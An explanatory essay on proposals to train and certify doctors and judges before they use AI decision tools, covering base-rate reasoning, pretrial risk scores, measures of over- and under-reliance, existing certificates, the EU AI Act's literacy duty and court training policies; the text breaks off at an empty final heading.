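# Certifying doctors, judges and other professionals to use AI decision tools

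## How doctors and judges misread algorithmic outputs, and what a certificate could attest

Doctors and judges can make mistakes by following an algorithm's output, ignoring it or misunderstanding it. One proposed remedy is to train and certify them before they may use the tool. Certification here means that a recognised body has formally stated that a person has met a standard, usually by passing a test.

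AI decision tools take data about a case and produce an assessment for a professional to act on. In a hospital, this may be a mark on a scan or a warning that a patient probably has a disease. In a court, it is usually a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. Judges see the score when deciding on bail, sentence or parole. The professional makes the final decision and is often the last person who can catch an error.

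Researchers use "over-reliance" for a professional's acceptance of a wrong output and "under-reliance" for rejection of a correct one. Misreading the output is a separate failure that can happen even when the tool works as its makers specified. A doctor who never accepts a faulty scan reading may still misunderstand what a correct one implies.

### What a positive result means

Suppose a clinic runs a diagnostic tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 10 (1%) have the disease. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of ill people, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of healthy people. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Of the 108 flagged patients, 9 are ill, so a flagged patient has about an 8% chance of being ill. Statisticians call this figure the positive predictive value.

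The flag is still useful. It raises the chance of illness from 1% to 8%, which may well justify a second, more exact test, and only one of the 892 patients whom the tool clears is ill. The mistake is to read the 90% on the label as the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. Psychologists call this confusion of sensitivity with predictive value the inverse fallacy. A closely related error, base-rate neglect, is ignoring how rare the disease was before the test.

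Odds give a shortcut to the same answer. The tool flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and the ratio of these two shares, 9, is its likelihood ratio. The rule is:

odds of illness after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is again a probability of about 8%. When a condition is this rare, a flag is right more often than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 99.

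A tool's predictive value therefore depends on the population it is used on. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. A positive result is correct 2% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, and 81.6% of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 do.

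Doctors have long found predictive values hard to estimate. *Explaining computation of predictive values* describes an early study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the predictive value of a screening mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the answer was 7.8%. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians from two hospitals, and between 57% and 93% of them got each problem wrong. Strict marking explains part of that, because four of the problems required the exact percentage, give or take rounding. The other four were multiple choice, with four options each. Random guessing would have produced 75% wrong answers on those, and between 57% and 80% of the physicians got each one wrong.

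The same study asked the physicians how sure they were of each answer, and combined correctness and confidence into one score. The score was negative for 21 of the 30, meaning that their wrong answers, weighted by confidence, outweighed their right ones. All 11 junior doctors scored below zero, as did 10 of the 19 specialists and senior physicians. As a group, the physicians did not score significantly higher than 56 students of psychology and medicine. The sample was small, and the problems concerned ordinary medical tests and gave every figure as a percentage. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* describes research that found counts of people, as in the 1,000-patient example, easier to reason with. But the arithmetic is the same for an AI tool that returns a flag, and there is no obvious reason why doctors would find it easier when the flag comes from software.

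### What "high risk" means in court

The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts in several US states use before trial, draws on nine items such as age at arrest and earlier convictions. It rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of any new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violence. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) compared these outputs with outcomes in 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. Of the 1,388 defendants with the violence flag, 12.7% had a new arrest or charge for a violent offence while their case was open, compared with 4.7% of those without the flag.

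Flagged defendants had well over twice the risk of the rest, but about seven in eight of them had no new violent arrest or charge. Defendants without the flag accounted for most of the violent arrests and charges, roughly 450 against 180, because there were far more of them. Even the top score for general reoffending corresponded to a rate of about 40%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the study describes its sample as released defendants but lists only 83.4% of them as released, and a person in jail has little chance of a new arrest.

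Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, found a smaller difference in Oregon. There, 10.1% of people with the flag were back in jail on a new violent charge before their case closed, compared with 5.8% of people without it. The county calculates the flag but leaves it out of the judges' report, reasoning that it would misinform them.

The main obstacle in court, as in the clinic, is that the predicted outcome is rare. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that where 3% of defendants are rearrested for violence, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Published studies put the ratio for current tools between 2 and 6, and the New Mexico counts give about 2.4. COMPAS, another American risk tool, did much better in data from Broward County, Florida, where 47% of its high-risk flags for violence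 were correct, but a broader definition of violent reoffending put the base rate there at 17.3%. Pollanen projects that at the usual pretrial base rates of 2% to 5%, the tool's flags would be right 8% to 18% of the time. The rates observed in New Mexico and Oregon fall in the same range.

A judge cannot tell from the words "high risk" whether the underlying rate is 13% or 47%. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports that professionals interpret this label very differently. It also reports that, in research on sexual offending, comparable tools may place the same person in different categories.

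A wrong output is also harder to identify in court than in medicine. A biopsy can show that a scan reading was mistaken, but a risk score gives a rate for a group. Most people with a given flag are never rearrested for violence, so one flagged defendant who is never rearrested does not show that the score was wrong. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out what would have happened after release. Over-reliance is therefore hard to count case by case. Misreading is much easier to demonstrate, because one can ask a judge what rate the label stands for and compare the answer with the recorded rate.

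### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

When the right answer is known, researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that the user rejects. Reliance is appropriate when both rates are low. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats it as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

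These error rates measure what people do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is a state of mind and only one influence on behaviour. A doctor who is short of time, for example, may accept a reading she distrusts. The error rates are also distinct from the psychological tendencies that may contribute to them. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence for it warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative, often after seeing it err. A radiologist may accept a wrong reading because of automation bias or because she lacks the skill to see the tumour, and a course that corrects the bias will not teach her that skill.

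An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows how the rates work. The researchers asked 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them dealers, to judge 16 sales listings each. Participants saw photographs, technical details, the asking price and a verdict from a multi-modal AI system, meaning one that reads images as well as text. They then had to call the price either reasonable or overpriced. Three car experts had settled the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Per 1,000 decisions, that comes to the following:

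| | Participant accepted | Participant rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 542 | 208 | 750 |
| AI was wrong | 153 | 97 | 250 |

Participants accepted 153 of the AI's 250 wrong verdicts, an over-reliance rate of about 61%, and rejected 208 of its 750 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of about 28%. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong verdict always gave the right one. Participants were therefore correct in the 542 cases where they accepted a correct verdict and the 97 where they rejected a wrong one, or about 64% of the total. The AI alone would have been correct in 75%.

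Some participants saw the AI's verdict with a written explanation, with separate verdicts drawn from the photographs and from the technical details, or with both. Under-reliance fell from 32% with the verdict alone to 23% with both additions. Over-reliance rose from 56% to 65%, but the differences in over-reliance across the four displays could have been due to chance. The effect was largest when the two separate verdicts agreed. Showing participants this agreement raised their acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

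Greater trust improved the overall score from 62% to 67% because the AI was better at the task than the people were. More trust can raise the score only to 75%, which is what someone who accepts every output would get, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. General suspicion moves both rates the other way. A person who rejects every output never accepts an error but scores 25%. Neither attitude can make the person and the tool together score higher than the tool alone. To do that, the user has to reject wrong outputs much more readily than right ones.

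How much more readily users must reject wrong advice than right advice depends on how often the tool is right. Rejections help overall only if they correct more errors than they introduce, and participants corrected 97 errors while introducing 208. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, they needed to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they rejected right advice, but they managed only 1.4 times. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the ratio must exceed 9, and at 95% it must exceed 19. As in testing for a rare disease, the rarer the errors are, the better the user must be at telling them apart from right advice. A certificate that attests skill at catching errors therefore becomes harder to earn as the tools improve.

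These numbers have two limitations. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, although they are not equally serious in medicine. A doctor who sends ten healthy patients for a second scan to find one tumour lowers her accuracy but may be right to do so. Used-car buyers are also not professionals judging cases in their own field, so trials of training with doctors matter more to the proposal.

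Participants saw the AI's verdict from the start, so the 61% includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter measure, in which users answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Over-reliance occurs only when wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, which isolates the AI's influence. But an error the doctor would have made anyway harms the patient just as much, so an examiner would have to decide whether a pass should reflect all the mistakes people make with the AI or only those it causes.

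### Training duties, certificates, credentialing and licences

Proposals use several words loosely for arrangements with quite different effects. These arrangements differ in who backs them, what they test and, most importantly, what happens to a professional without the credential.

| | Who issues or imposes it | What it tests | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training duty | A legislature, regulator or employer imposes it; a course provider records completion | Often only attendance | Someone has broken a rule, but the professional can usually still use the tool |
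| Certificate | A recognised body, such as a professional college | Performance against a set standard, usually in an examination | Use remains lawful unless another rule demands the certificate |
| Credentialing | A hospital or other employer | Whether a named person is fit for a given task or tool, judged on certificates, past work or supervised cases | The person may not do that task at that institution |
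| Licence | The state, or a body that the state empowers | Whatever the law prescribes | Use is forbidden throughout the jurisdiction |

The proposal to certify professionals before they may use AI tools requires both an examination and a rule barring uncertified use. An examination doesn't create such a rule by itself. First-aid certificates and driving licences both usually follow a course and a test, but anyone may bandage a wound without the certificate, while driving on a public road requires the licence. Hospitals could bar uncertified doctors through credentialing, since they already decide which procedures each doctor may perform. Judges have no employer with quite that authority, so a rule keeping risk scores from uncertified judges would probably have to come from statute or the courts' own rules.

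What a certificate could truthfully attest depends on the test behind it. A record of attendance shows that a doctor was present when someone explained the example of the 1,000 patients. A written test can show that she can do the calculation herself, and a similar test could ask a judge for the rearrest rate behind a label. Either might be labelled AI literacy, the knowledge and skill that let a person use an AI system and judge its outputs. Neither would show that she rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones. To establish that, an examiner has to give her a series of cases with the tool's output attached and the correct answers known, and include seeded errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose to see whether she catches them. The examiner also has to score the right outputs she rejects, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

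## The case for certifying professionals who use AI

The fullest recent argument for certifying the users of clinical AI is in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). They write that there "may be benefits to considering" programmes that certify clinicians for each specific AI tool.

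Some proponents of certification argue that a surgeon using an AI system must understand the model's limits, notice bias in its output, interpret its data correctly and know when to override it, whereas a new surgical instrument mostly requires new hand skills. Surgeons may not learn this well through practice alone, because they often cannot see why a deep-learning model gave a particular answer and may use it a hundred times without meeting the kind of patient on whom it fails. One example of misuse these proponents give is applying a risk score for planned hernia repairs to an emergency trauma patient. They would therefore certify training in the tool's known failure modes, the limits of its performance and its proper uses.

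Hospitals already combine their own credentialing with certificates from specialty boards, and Hashimoto and colleagues want them to look to specialty societies for similar guidance on AI tools. They do not describe an examination or say how long a certificate would last. They accept that a certificate cannot prevent every misuse, so they also want developers to build in limits on where a tool can be used. For example, a certified doctor might use a tool trained on Crohn's disease for a patient with ulcerative colitis, a closely related condition, and get a wrong answer.

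### What a certificate would tell patients and courts

The white paper's most distinctive argument concerns informed consent. Before an operation, a surgeon must explain the procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues think she should also disclose her training and experience with any AI system she will use. Patients have a right under British and EU law to know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

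A surgeon's experience with an AI tool is awkward to disclose, because a patient cannot easily judge whether forty cases and an afternoon's course are enough. If hospitals required a certificate, the surgeon would either hold it or not, which Hashimoto and colleagues call an "objective, binary confirmation of competence". If a surgeon without the certificate used the tool without telling the patient, and the patient came to harm, a court could find that she breached her duty to obtain informed consent, even if she performed the operation to the accepted standard. Her lack of a certificate would be a matter of record, whereas in an ordinary malpractice case the two sides would argue over what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done.

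This would simplify one part of a lawsuit, but a patient in most American states would still have to show that the missing information would have changed the decision to go ahead. The argument also works only once an authority requires the certificate. While certificates are voluntary and few surgeons hold one, patients can learn little from the fact that a particular surgeon lacks one. A yes-or-no answer is also a crude measure of skill, because two surgeons who score just above and just below the pass mark are about equally good, yet only one could tell patients that she is certified. A surgeon's certification status is worth disclosing only if certified surgeons make fewer mistakes with the tool.

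None of this carries over easily to courts. A defendant does not consent to a risk score the way a patient consents to surgery, and American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings. The case for certifying judges has to rest on the harm to defendants and the public when judges misread scores.

### An annual licence for Australian doctors

*What if you fail your annual AI medical license driving test?*, a column in the Australian doctors' trade publication The Medical Republic, describes a much less official idea. According to the columnist, unnamed people in government are still only considering an "AI driving license", and most of the details are the columnist's own guesses about how it would work. Neither the health department nor the Medical Board of Australia appears to have published such a plan. In August 2026, doctors generally had to complete 50 hours of continuing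 education a year across three categories, according to a guide for doctors by Auld (2026).

In the columnist's version, doctors would attend a couple of webinars or lectures, then sit an online test every year. Those who failed could not use AI in consultations until they passed. Anyone who used it anyway might face action from AHPRA, the agency that registers Australian health professionals. Doctors who avoid AI would not need the licence, but they would probably have to tell their patients that they don't use it and declare this each year when renewing their registration.

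The column compares the licence with the CPR module that Australian doctors already complete, which takes two to three hours of supervised training every three years. Ramesh Manocha, who runs HealthEd, a continuing education company for GPs, thinks three years would be too long for AI because the technology and the rules are changing so fast. He also asks whether the government would want to license skill in using the tools, knowledge of their risks, or both. He and the head of another education company, Medcast, support the idea in principle, though both companies could gain business from it.

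The CPR comparison makes the proposal look practical, but by the columnist's own account, nobody fails the CPR course. Doctors could also retake the AI test as often as they liked. A candidate with a 30% chance of passing at each attempt has an 83% chance of passing within five attempts, even without learning anything in between. A licence on those terms would ensure that every doctor had covered the material, much as a training duty does, but it would screen out very few. Longer waits between attempts and fresh questions each time would make a pass better evidence of competence, but would also keep more doctors from using the tools.

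### Testing new doctors in Canada

*Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* (Kelly, Forgie and Walker, 2026) proposes testing doctors on AI in examinations they already have to pass. AI literacy, fairness and data governance would make up 5% to 10% of written content and of practical stations, where examiners watch candidates perform set clinical tasks. A candidate might have to respond to an AI recommendation that conflicts with her own judgement, or obtain a patient's consent to care that involves AI. Medical schools would have to show accreditors that they teach the subject, and students would have to use an AI tool safely under supervision before graduating or obtaining a licence to practise.

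The main reason to use compulsory examinations is that optional teaching has reached few students. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 85% of Canadian medical students reported no formal AI education, though that figure is probably out of date. As a precedent, they note that many schools quickly introduced courses and simulations when Canada's national bodies strengthened their expectations on patient safety.

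They also predict that if examiners add questions on AI before schools have trained their teachers and set up simulated patient records, students will memorise terminology without practising decisions. In an exercise they propose, a student changes a simulated patient's vital signs and history, sees how the AI's estimate of sepsis risk changes, and writes down why she accepts or overrides it. This resembles the work much more closely than a question about the definition of automation bias does, but a single decision to accept or override a score is not enough to establish an error rate.

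This proposal has the strongest sanction, because a student who fails cannot become a doctor, and it needs no new certifying body. But it would test doctors only once, at the start of their careers, on tools that may have changed completely a few years later, and it would not test doctors already in practice.

### Courts and general users

For courts, the closest equivalent is *Requirement 6*, published in 2019 by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, researchers and civil-society groups. It calls for regular training for judges, lawyers and court employees on how a risk tool works, what its scores or its "low", "medium" and "high" labels mean, how often it is wrong, and how to challenge a classification. Clerks and pretrial staff would also learn to enter data correctly, since a wrong entry can distort a score before the judge sees it. The coalition does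 not call for an examination or specify a penalty for judges who skip the training. It also says more research is needed on which forms of training would help.

*The AI Driver's Licence* goes to the other extreme and would require a licence for anyone who uses a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, a group that includes many medical tools. Users would spend an estimated five to twelve hours on an online course and test. The proposal also includes a means of enforcement, which the medical proposals lack. The organisation that provides the AI system would have to check each user's licence before granting access, and would face penalties if it did not. A hospital could check licences through its login system, which would be far easier than asking a regulator to find out which doctors had consulted an AI.

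### The certificates that already exist

Doctors can already earn voluntary certificates in AI. The best known comes from the American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (ABAIM), a non-profit organisation founded in 2020. A review course lasts two days, according to the course page at CHOC, a Californian children's hospital, and the two-hour examination has 100 questions. The course is open to anyone interested, including executives, entrepreneurs and high-school students.

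A year after its launch, ABAIM was claiming less for its certificate. AuntMinnie's *New credentialing body formed for AI* reported at the launch that the organisation promised "board certification" and an "advanced understanding" of AI. In Healthcare Innovation's *American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Provides Training, Certification* (2021), founder Anthony Chang said that the course makes people "conversational" in the subject, and fellow founder Orest Boyko said that certificate holders have learned its basic concepts. Board certification was by then a goal the founders were still working towards.

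Their model is clinical informatics, the specialty concerned with health data and computer systems. According to AMIA, the American informatics association, candidates for certification in that specialty must already be certified by a recognised specialty board. ABAIM was still teaching in November 2025, when it ran a session listed as AIMed's *American Board of AI in Medicine (ABAIM) primer, part one*.

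The American College of Preventive Medicine (ACPM) has taken a different route to official recognition by offering a ten-module online course, *Artificial Intelligence in Preventive Medicine & Public Health Certification Course*. ACPM's launch notice said the course would help physicians gain a "focused practice designation" in AI, a mark of extra expertise within a specialty. The American Board of Medical Specialties, which approves these designations, had not approved one for AI by March 2026 (ABMS, 2026). In the fields it lists, such as bariatric surgery and emergency ultrasound, the first designations were awarded one to four years after approval. At that pace, a certificate for a specific AI tool could arrive after the hospital had replaced the tool.

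The schemes differ most in their scope and in what happens to people who do not take part:

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who runs it | What it covers | How often | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Clinicians | Hospitals, guided by specialty societies | One specific tool | Not stated | Possible breach of informed consent |
| The Medical Republic | Doctors who use AI | Government or the Medical Board | Medical AI in general | Yearly at first | No AI in consultations; possible AHPRA action |
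| Kelly and colleagues | Medical students | Schools and existing examining bodies | Medical AI in general | Before graduation or licensing | No degree or licence to practise |
| Partnership on AI | Judges, lawyers and court staff | The jurisdiction | The court's risk tool | "Regular" | Not stated |
| *The AI Driver's Licence* | All users of high-risk AI | Independent organisations, under international standards | All high-risk systems | Once, unless new models require retraining | No access; penalties for breaches |
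| ABAIM certificate | Anyone interested | ABAIM | Medical AI in general | Not stated | Nothing |

### The argument in steps

The proposals rest on similar reasoning, although none of them sets it out in full. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Professionals who misuse AI tools harm third parties, such as patients and defendants, who usually did not choose the tool and cannot check its output. (Empirical)
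2. Professionals cannot reliably judge whether they are competent to use such a tool. (Empirical)
3. Employers, left to themselves, train them too little. (Empirical)
4. A test can identify the people who will use the tool well at work. (Empirical)
5. An authority may bar people from an activity that endangers others until they pass such a test, provided that the bar prevents more harm than it causes. (A value judgement with an empirical condition)

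Therefore, authorities should require professionals to pass a test before they use these tools.

The first premise is plausible because doctors and judges make decisions about other people, but the proposals include no estimate of how often misuse causes serious harm. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the danger mostly with hypothetical cases.

The second has better support. Many physicians in the study by Hefter and colleagues were sure of wrong answers. Chang gives a similar reason for founding ABAIM: many people thought they knew about AI but had no basis for the belief. Yet current rules leave much to self-assessment. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to use their "professional judgement" when applying its guidance to AI tools, and *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports that regulators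 in comparable countries do the same.

There is little evidence for the third premise. The Canadian figure concerns medical schools, and Hashimoto and colleagues say only that many hospitals probably lack the money and expertise to oversee AI on their own. Still, there is a reasonable economic argument for the premise. A hospital pays the full cost of training its staff, but patients bear much of the harm when training is poor, so the hospital may spend too little on it.

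The fourth premise distinguishes certification from its closest alternative, mandatory training. If employers train too little, a law could require more training without requiring a certificate. Certification improves on such a law only if the examination can identify people who still cannot use the tool safely after the course. An examination that tests only vocabulary would add cost and reassurance but little safety.

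The condition in the fifth premise is easy to overlook. Supporters tend to compare certified users with uncertified ones, but a doctor who fails the test goes back to working without the tool. Suppose that doctors working alone miss 20 tumours in every 100, uncertified doctors with AI miss 15, and certified doctors with AI miss 12. For every 100 tumours, doctors who pass then find three more than they would have found uncertified, but doctors who are barred miss five more. With these numbers, the rule helps only if more than five doctors gain the extra skill for every three it bars, assuming that they see equal numbers of patients. If uncertified doctors do worse with AI than without it, the case for barring them is strong. Some of those barred may also turn to general-purpose chatbots, which regulators have not authorised for clinical decisions.

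### Who takes the blame

A certificate might also make it easier to blame a professional for a machine's failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how responsibility for accidents in automated systems falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver.

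One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but the design of the controls had misled them, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Much of the early press coverage blamed human error. Her other main case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Reactor operators and airline pilots need licences, but passing a test did not protect the people in either case from this kind of blame.

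A certified surgeon could find herself in a similar position. If the AI misleads her, the hospital and the software company can point out that she passed a course on that very tool. A column in The Medical Republic predicts that the main message of the Australian training will be that errors are the doctor's responsibility. It adds that AI companies are keen to spread this message because it helps them avoid being regulated as makers of medical devices. The column also imagines a junior hospital doctor in the sixteenth hour of a shift. She may have passed the test easily and still be too tired to question the output, and a certificate would give her no control over her hours.

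Supporters of certification can reply that doctors already carry this risk. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, and as tools improve, clinicians may also face claims for ignoring good advice. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software. A psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that, without clear law, every decision made with AI feels "like standing on sand". On this view, certification gives doctors the knowledge to meet a duty they already have and a recognised standard to cite in their defence.

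Hashimoto and colleagues also argue that the surgeon should not carry all the liability. A developer can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of known limits, and a hospital can be liable for choosing or maintaining a system badly. A certificate for one specific tool could help divide responsibility among surgeon, developer and hospital, because someone would have to list the tool's failure modes in order to teach them. If the tool then failed in a way not on the list, the surgeon could show that nobody had warned her.

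That reply works much better for a tool-specific certificate than for a general licence, which comes with no such list. Even for a specific tool, it depends on developers disclosing the failures they know about and on courts giving weight to the list. Companies can also use contracts to shift liability back to hospitals. In the white paper, Hashimoto and colleagues want to certify surgeons partly because surgeons cannot examine the model's reasoning, but the same opacity limits how many of its errors even a well-trained surgeon can catch.

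The objection therefore applies mainly to certification introduced without changes to liability or hospitals' duties. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that institutions should share responsibility for training, credentialing and technical support, so that individual clinicians do not carry the whole burden. In Britain, a commission recommended in September 2026 that new AI models, rather than doctors, should start on "L-plates" (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). One response in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* regretted that the commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law, which could protect doctors from blame for software errors.

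## The case for required training without a certificate

The certification schemes described so far are either proposals or voluntary courses. Legislators and court administrators who have made binding rules mostly require employers to train the people who use AI, but do not require those people to pass an examination.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of a hospital

The broadest rule of this kind is in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act gives separate duties to the "provider", usually the company that develops an AI system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it at work. A hospital or court is normally a deployer. Three of the Act's articles concern the people who see the system's output.

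Suppose a hospital buys software that marks suspected tumours on scans. Article 14 requires the developer to design it so that the radiologist who oversees it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its marks correctly, disregard or reverse them, stop the software, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. They need authority because a radiologist who notices a false mark but may not overrule it cannot protect the patient.

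Article 4, on AI literacy, covers a much larger group, since it includes everyone who operates AI on the hospital's behalf, such as a clerk who drafts appointment letters with a chatbot. It applies to all AI systems, whereas Articles 14 and 26(2) apply only to those the Act classes as high-risk.

None of the three articles requires an examination. Article 26(2) comes closest because it refers to the competence of particular people, but it lets the hospital decide how to establish it. Article 14 is weaker because it refers to awareness of automation bias, and a radiologist can be aware of that bias and still accept a wrong mark.

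### How Article 4 became weaker

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Employers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

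The European Commission, which proposed the amendment, had wanted to remove the employers' duty altogether. A negotiating text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets its position beside those of the Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament:

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, to their best extent |
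| Commission, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council, March 2026 | The Commission and member states | The same, with a reminder that Article 26(2) imposes separate training duties for high-risk systems |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |
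| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |

The negotiators kept Parliament's wording almost unchanged, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They dropped the Council's reminder about Article 26(2), but this did not remove the duties in that article.

In the preamble, the legislators said that a strict duty would not suit every type of organisation and that it burdened smaller businesses in particular. They referred to data on this burden but cited none. Their reasons are fairly persuasive for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails but much less so for a hospital whose doctors use AI to look for cancer, and Article 4 sets one standard for both.

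The practical change is smaller than the change in wording. The original duty was already one of effort, because it included the phrase "to their best extent", and the Commission did not ask for certificates under it. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, an employer could rely on internal records of its training. The Commission expected a programme to give staff a general understanding of AI and to reflect the organisation's role, the risks of its systems, and what its staff already knew. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, warned in its guidance that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and that high-risk systems might need extra measures.

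Regulators also had almost no opportunity to settle what the original wording meant by a "sufficient" level. DLA Piper's *AI Literacy* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when national authorities were expected to start supervising, and the amendment came into force six days before that. If regulators had settled the meaning, they might eventually have specified a test, but the new wording gives them much less basis for one.

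### When the stricter duties begin

Of the three, only Article 4 applies now. The 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26(2). They will apply to high-risk systems used in the administration of justice from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

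The high-risk duties do not apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date unless the developer later changes its design significantly. A private clinic could therefore keep using a scan reader first sold in 2027 without coming under Article 26(2). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

The regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU law, such as the law on medical devices, already gives equal protection. This power covers the developer's duty to design software that people can oversee (Article 14), but not a hospital's duty to choose competent overseers (Article 26).

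### Courts that make training a condition of use

New York has gone further than the EU in one respect. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announces a policy that requires all judges, and all court employees with computer access, to complete an initial AI course and continuing training. They may not use generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) on a court device or for court work until they finish the initial course. The policy does not mention a test.

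The course is one of several controls. Staff may use only approved products, must check everything the AI produces, and may not enter confidential information into public systems. Judges may not use AI in decisions they are ethically obliged to make themselves.

Like a licence, this rule bars people from using a tool until they qualify, but they qualify by completing training rather than by passing an exam. It shows that a court system can impose such a bar on judges through its own policy. However, the bar covers only generative AI. Risk scores are usually statistical calculations, so the rule does not stop a judge who has not taken the course from reading a defendant's score.

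Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reported in June 2026 that the National Center for State Courts, which assists state courts, knew of no state system that had specifically mandated AI training for judicial officers. This conflicts with the text of New York's policy, which plainly includes judges. The centre may have overlooked that policy or meant a narrower kind of mandate.

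California has no statewide training rule either. Its Judicial Council required the superior court in each of the state's 58 counties to adopt a policy on generative AI, but the council offers no AI training itself. The courts of Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties made training compulsory. Los Angeles County's court offers training, but its rules do not require it. New Jersey's courts built their own AI system and offer judges training in it. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had not yet offered judges any guidance.

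Each of the 94 federal court districts sets its own AI policy. Law360 cites a Northwestern University survey in which 60% of responding federal judges had used AI in their judicial work. Judges who are interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and the figure doesn't distinguish a judge who tried a chatbot once from one who uses it every day. Even so, many judges have started using these tools without waiting for a training rule. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who favours the technology, called the courts "woefully deficient" in vetting AI tools and training judges to use them. He and two other judges founded a group that offers such training, and about 350 judges had joined by June 2026.

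Michele Neitz, who runs a centre that trains judges in new technology, thinks that failing to train them harms litigants. She also acknowledges that mandatory training is a heavy burden on judges who already face backlogs. An examination would add to that burden, since judges would have to prepare for it and some would have to retake it.

### A European curriculum for judges

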